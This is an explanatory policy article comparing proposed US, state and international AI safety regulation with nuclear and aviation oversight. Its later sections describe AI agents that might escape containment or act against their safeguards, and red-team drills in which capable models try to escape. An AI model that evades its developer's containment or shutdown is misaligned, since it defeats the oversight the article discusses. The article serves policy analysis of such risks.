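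Since January 2026, California's law has required large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. But most of the incidents it defines involve death, injury or a catastrophe, so developers may not have to report agents that reach the internet without hurting anyone. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for these companies. New York's law will require reports within 72 hours.

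California has also passed two laws on auditing. One creates a framework for organisations that verify AI safety, and the other creates a public register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). In November, experts advising the governor recommended further measures that have not yet been adopted: state safety standards, independent testing during training, wider incident reporting and the power to order an emergency shutdown.

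The US government relies mostly on promises. In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord with President Donald Trump that provides for internal and external auditors. The accord is voluntary, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Under a separate order from June, companies may give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before wider release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the criteria for this review are secret and that neither side has to publish the results.

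The June order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) lends this some support. It reports that an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days in the summer, and companies may comply because refusing would hurt them more. If this is a licence, it lacks published criteria that would let outsiders judge it. De Mooy suggests copying the old export rules for encryption, which made public which products needed permission but kept the government's assessment methods secret.

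Companies can also face lawsuits for harm that no safety rule anticipated. Amodei wants them to remain liable even if they have followed every rule, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). But the threat of a lawsuit is a weak deterrent against the largest harms, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. If a model has a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of causing $10 trillion in damage, the expected damage is $1 billion a year. A company worth $1 trillion would expect to lose only $100 million of that. Compulsory insurance would make companies pay something in advance, but insurers need an accident rate to set a price, and none could cover $10 trillion.

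### Who could stop a model?

The proposal that borrows most directly from older technologies is *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), which is unsigned and dated 17 November. NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and several security and health agencies would have six months to define hazard levels for AI, like those for nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and each level would require particular safeguards. Federal examiners working inside the leading companies would check the safeguards while developers build a model.

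Such examiners would address the York engineers' complaint about timing. But the proposal sets no numerical limit on risk and does not say that the examiners could halt a training run. It also discusses penalties for concealing risks only in connection with military AI. Examiners who spend years with the same people may also start to think like them, which is why the NRC moves its resident inspectors to another plant after at most seven years.

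Anthropic's draft federal law would limit government power more tightly. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion in damage, according to the law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. Like xAI's framework, this test specifies how severe the harm must be, but not how probable.

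*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) has since called for risk assessments, audits and a limit on how fast AI improves itself. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor, according to *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (The National, 2026). Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait and has postponed training its next model by at least six weeks.

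A bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would require the National Security Agency (NSA) to review models before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. A developer could release its model if the NSA missed the deadline. This would protect companies from endless delays, but it would let models through unchecked whenever the NSA was short of staff. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a federal AI department and a permanent ban on superintelligence, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

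| Proposal | Who would check | How someone could stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| Unsigned framework | Federal examiners inside companies | Not stated |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | The department asks a federal judge |
| Gottheimer and Lawler | NSA, within 30 days, plus a possible 30 more | Release generally depends on following the NSA's recommendations |
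| California's experts | Independent testers using state standards | The state orders a shutdown in an emergency |
| Sanders | A new federal department | Advanced development stops until safety rules exist |

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI proposed a series of capability limits. A company would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate before its models passed each one. OpenAI did not settle who would enforce this. It wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

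perplexity = 1 ÷ (typical probability the model gives to the actual next word)

A model that gives the right word a 10% chance on average, using the geometric mean, has a perplexity of 10, and a better model has a lower one. The measure is precise and takes little compute, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that it is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI publishes.

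Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December. Democrats will control it from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes, so a bill that Trump vetoed would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

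### Standards set by the industry or by an international body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to found a joint standards body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, in early 2027, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The body could organise peer inspections like those in the nuclear industry. Inspectors from rival companies could check things that reveal no trade secrets, such as whether staff respond to alarms and whether staged escapes get noticed. But they would lack the backing of a strong regulator, which nuclear inspectors have.

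OpenAI also wants international standards that define good evidence and minimum safeguards, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. In aviation, the International Civil Aviation Organization sets standards that its 193 member countries write into their own laws. It audits how well countries supervise their airlines but can't punish countries that do this poorly. Instead, other governments restrict airlines from those countries.

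An AI body could set standards and audit national regulators in the same way, but enforcement would be harder. An airliner has to land at an airport, where officials can turn it away. A government could similarly block a paid AI service from a country that failed an audit, but it could do much less about a model that people can download.

### Where the comparisons break down

An aviation regulator can ground every aircraft of one type because there are few of them and each needs a runway and mechanics, whereas a copied AI model may need only a powerful computer. Safeguards therefore have to prevent the first theft, and any approval of an open-weight model has to come before its release. Copying also has a safety advantage, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can correct it or switch it off for every user within hours. Airlines waited 20 months for the US to approve the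 repaired 737 MAX.

AI models also change faster than regulators are used to. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra a month after GPT-6 Astra. If each review took 60 days and a new version appeared every 30, two versions would always be waiting for approval. A regulator could instead approve a range of changes in advance and require a full review only for a model that went beyond it. This would require a way to measure how much a model has changed, but small changes in training can produce unexpected behaviour.

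A safety case is meant to show that a system is safe for a stated use, which works poorly for general-purpose models. Developers can partly solve this by writing the case for a specific setting, such as a training run without internet access or a product that checks its customers' identity. The case then covers only that setting, and the developer needs a new one before moving the model to another.

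The largest difference is that a model may act against its safeguards. An agent that searches for a weak point can make an unlikely failure happen. Nuclear security is therefore a better comparison than nuclear safety. American nuclear plants must be able to withstand an attack by a group with specified skills and weapons, and a team plays the attackers in an exercise at least every three years. An AI developer could similarly state the most capable model its containment can hold, and have models that capable try to escape. OpenAI already uses its strongest models this way, though an outside team should choose the methods and judge the result.

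Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* compares AI with the aircraft of the 1920s, which took decades of accidents and research to become safe. The column also notes that this way of learning would fail if an AI accident could make humanity lose control. Developers can and should learn from small break-ins, but they won't be able to use a safety record to predict an accident that happens only once.

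### Cost, incumbents and China

Licences and audits cost money and delay useful products. The direct cost is modest if the rules cover only the largest companies. Anthropic suggests limiting them to companies that develop very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A $20 million audit would take 2% of the research budget of a company spending $1 billion. The delay is a larger burden. If each model takes six months to build with the help of the last one, adding a 90-day wait would make it nine months and slow progress by a third. Supporters want this slowdown because it gives safety researchers time to catch up, but it would also harm people who would have benefited from faster medical research.

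Critics also fear that the biggest companies will write rules that suit themselves. Three of them are founding the planned standards body, and Anthropic's draft would override some state laws and stop federal agencies other than the Commerce Department from suspending a model. Exempting smaller developers spares them the cost of compliance, but a small company can still adapt a powerful open-weight model. Thresholds should therefore depend on what a model can do as well as who makes it. The government also needs its own experts to write and check the rules. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) predicts that Congress will ask whether changes in leadership and staff have weakened the federal AI testing centre, which has been renamed twice.

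Trump argues that strict rules would let China catch up. Amodei replies that the United States can be careful without losing its lead if it stops China from obtaining advanced chips, using American data centres remotely or copying American models. This depends on the controls working, and Lau and colleagues report allegations that a major Nvidia customer helped restricted chips reach China. The restrictions would also suit Amodei's company, Anthropic, which competes with Chinese companies. Some safety rules also help the United States compete, such as those that make models harder for China to steal.

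The waiting period is a harder case. If American developers had a six-month lead and Chinese developers did not slow down, two 90-day waits would use up that lead. Anyone proposing such a wait therefore needs either export controls strong enough to slow China by a similar amount or an agreement that both countries will wait.
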